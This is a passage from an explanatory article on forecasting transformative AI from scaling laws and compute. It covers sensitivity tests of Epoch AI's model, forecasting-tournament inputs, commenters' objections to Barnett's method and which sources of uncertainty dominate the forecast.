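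Hardware and algorithmic progress may also slow together. *A compute-based framework* notes that the two contributed about equally to progress in chess engines and two kinds of mathematical solver. This may be because some ideas only work on large computers, or because finding good ideas takes many experiments. In either case, a slowdown in hardware would also slow algorithmic progress, and a model that draws the two rates independently would leave out this link.

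Algorithmic progress can partly make up for a bad extrapolation, because developers who find that the curve bends can look for a training recipe that avoids the bend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that fast software progress could let developers build very capable systems with much less compute than today's methods require, but that this depends on how fast the progress really is.

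New recipes might also change the slope. In the most optimistic estimate in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026), architectural improvements make loss fall as C^(−1/2). If the excess loss followed that exponent from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP onward, the worked example would need about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁵.

### Published sensitivity tests

Convergence Analysis tested the interactive model in 2024, when the model's median arrival year was 2033. The default slowdown factor had an 80% range of 6.6 to 433. The table's middle column shows how far each change moves the median compute requirement on the original Chinchilla curve, before the 5/7 adjustment.

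| Change to the inputs | Added compute (orders of magnitude) | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100 | 2.5 | 2039 |
| k ten times larger | 6.5 | 2057 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 8.0 | 2076 |

The first 2.5 orders of magnitude add six years, and the last row adds more than five years per order of magnitude because growth is slower later in the century.

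To test the curve, Convergence Analysis switched to Epoch AI's notebook, which uses somewhat different assumptions. Replacing Hoffmann's constants with the refitted ones lowered the median compute requirement for transformative AI from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and moved its median arrival from 2054 to 2044. The probability that it arrives by 2050 rose from 43% to 62%.

Convergence Analysis also tried the constants fitted with the five runs that the replication had excluded as outliers, which made the dates earlier still. With those constants, the worked example needs about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 3 × 10³², so including or excluding five of the 245 runs changes the answer by more than an order of magnitude.

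Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tested the model's growth rates using forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and 89 experts. They had forecast spending and algorithmic progress but not the compute requirement, so Hadshar put their figures into an early version of the model and left its other inputs unchanged.

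| Output | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth made the largest difference. Epoch AI assumed growth of 34% to 91% per year, the superforecasters 6% to 11%, and the experts 6% to 20%. The tournament closed in October 2022, before Epoch AI had published the research behind its inputs. The superforecasters put the cost of the largest training run at $35 million, although GPT-4 had already cost an estimated $50 million. Epoch AI later raised its own growth assumptions.

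The participants also directly forecast the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 15%. The superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts 16%, whereas the model gives 53% and 65% with their inputs. Even a forecaster who saw no chance of transformative AI outside the model would need to give the model a weight of only about 7% to match the superforecasters' forecast, or 25% to match the experts'. The demanding definition explains part of the gap. For artificial general intelligence, defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, the direct forecasts were 13% and 25%. Participants may also have rejected several parts of the model, so the gap isn't necessarily due to distrust of the scaling law alone.

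### Objections and replies

One commenter on Barnett's post argued that the floor depends on the architecture, training method and dataset, and need not match the entropy of language. Barnett agreed, but replied that the two should coincide for a sufficiently flexible family of models. He conceded that real models might not get there because of limits such as context length. Even if his reply is right in theory, the forecast remains vulnerable to the objection, because a gap of 0.002 nats between the floor and the entropy is enough to change it fiftyfold.

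The same commenter asked why a loss on predicting tokens should indicate human-level reasoning when people predict tokens worse than GPT models do. Barnett met this objection by pointing out that the method depends on how well people can tell a model's writing from a person's. That is a different skill from predicting text, which has almost nothing to do with the method.

Barnett answered objections about scientific discovery less fully. When one commenter objected that important papers go beyond everything written before them, he replied that GPT-3.5 already wrote original poetry, and that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences. Another commenter said that science requires observing the world. Barnett agreed, and said it was questionable to assume that transformative AI would soon follow from AI that reasons well. So even if the curve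 and the judge behave as expected, the method estimates only the compute needed for a good reasoner, and economic transformation depends on some unknown further step.

Other comments suggest that the forecast is too low. The length of a finished paper may understate the reasoning behind it, since a short equation can take a great deal of thought. The assumption of a stationary ergodic process also leaves out how text depends on outside events, and one commenter thought this biases the forecast towards earlier dates. Another worried that laboratories had already used most scientific papers, so extra training data might reduce the average loss without improving scientific ability.

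One objection is that these forecasts may overestimate the compute needed for transformative AI. By one commenter's estimate, a person takes six or seven orders of magnitude longer than a model to write a paper, so a model that could match scientists would be "ridiculously overpowered". A slower or less capable system might be transformative much earlier.

A reader of *A compute-based framework* complained that it seemed to use upper-bound assumptions as an overall forecast. The author replied that he didn't treat the upper bound as his forecast, and pointed to his own, lower estimate. Readers of a published chart can easily miss the difference between the two.

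A commenter on Convergence Analysis's article questioned its remark that Epoch AI's median was "just" two decades earlier than Cotra's. A co-author replied that reasonable changes to the inputs could move a median by that much, and that two quite different methods had both predicted transformative AI within a few decades. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods differ mainly in how they estimate the compute required. Both also project hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and similar projections will produce similar dates.

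### The curve's share of the uncertainty

Sempere expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws continue. Barnett and Besiroglu thought k might be more uncertain than the curve. The table shows each source of uncertainty in orders of magnitude of required compute, with everything else held at the central values of the worked example.

| Source | Effect on required compute (orders of magnitude) |
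|---|---|
| k, as polled | standard deviation of 5.2 |
| Slowdown, as polled | standard deviation of 4.6 |
| Curve constants, as varied in the interactive model | standard deviation of about 4 |
| Refitted constants instead of the originals | 2.5 lower |
| 5% chance of a break per order, lowering the exponent by 0.05 | 1.8 higher on average, standard deviation of 2.2 |
| Slow second component, from the invented example | about 20 higher |

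In the original report, k accounts for 56% of the variance, the slowdown for 44% and the curve for none. In the interactive model the shares are roughly 41%, 32% and 27%. But many of the simulated curves behind that 27% contradict the measured runs. If the Chinchilla formula is right, the curve's true share is smaller, and k and the slowdown account for most of the variance, as Barnett and Besiroglu thought.

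If the formula is wrong, Sempere's view is more plausible. The value in the last row alone exceeds the standard deviations of k and the slowdown combined, and it comes from a curve that would look almost straight over six orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how much probability to give such a curve, so its share of the total uncertainty is also a judgement.

Growth rates don't affect the compute requirement in effective FLOP, but they strongly affect the forecast date. Another commenter put Barnett's central range, 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, into a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI speeds up its own development. The resulting dates ran from 2029 to 2044. Doubling the assumed returns to software research narrowed that 15-year range to six years, from 2027 to 2033.
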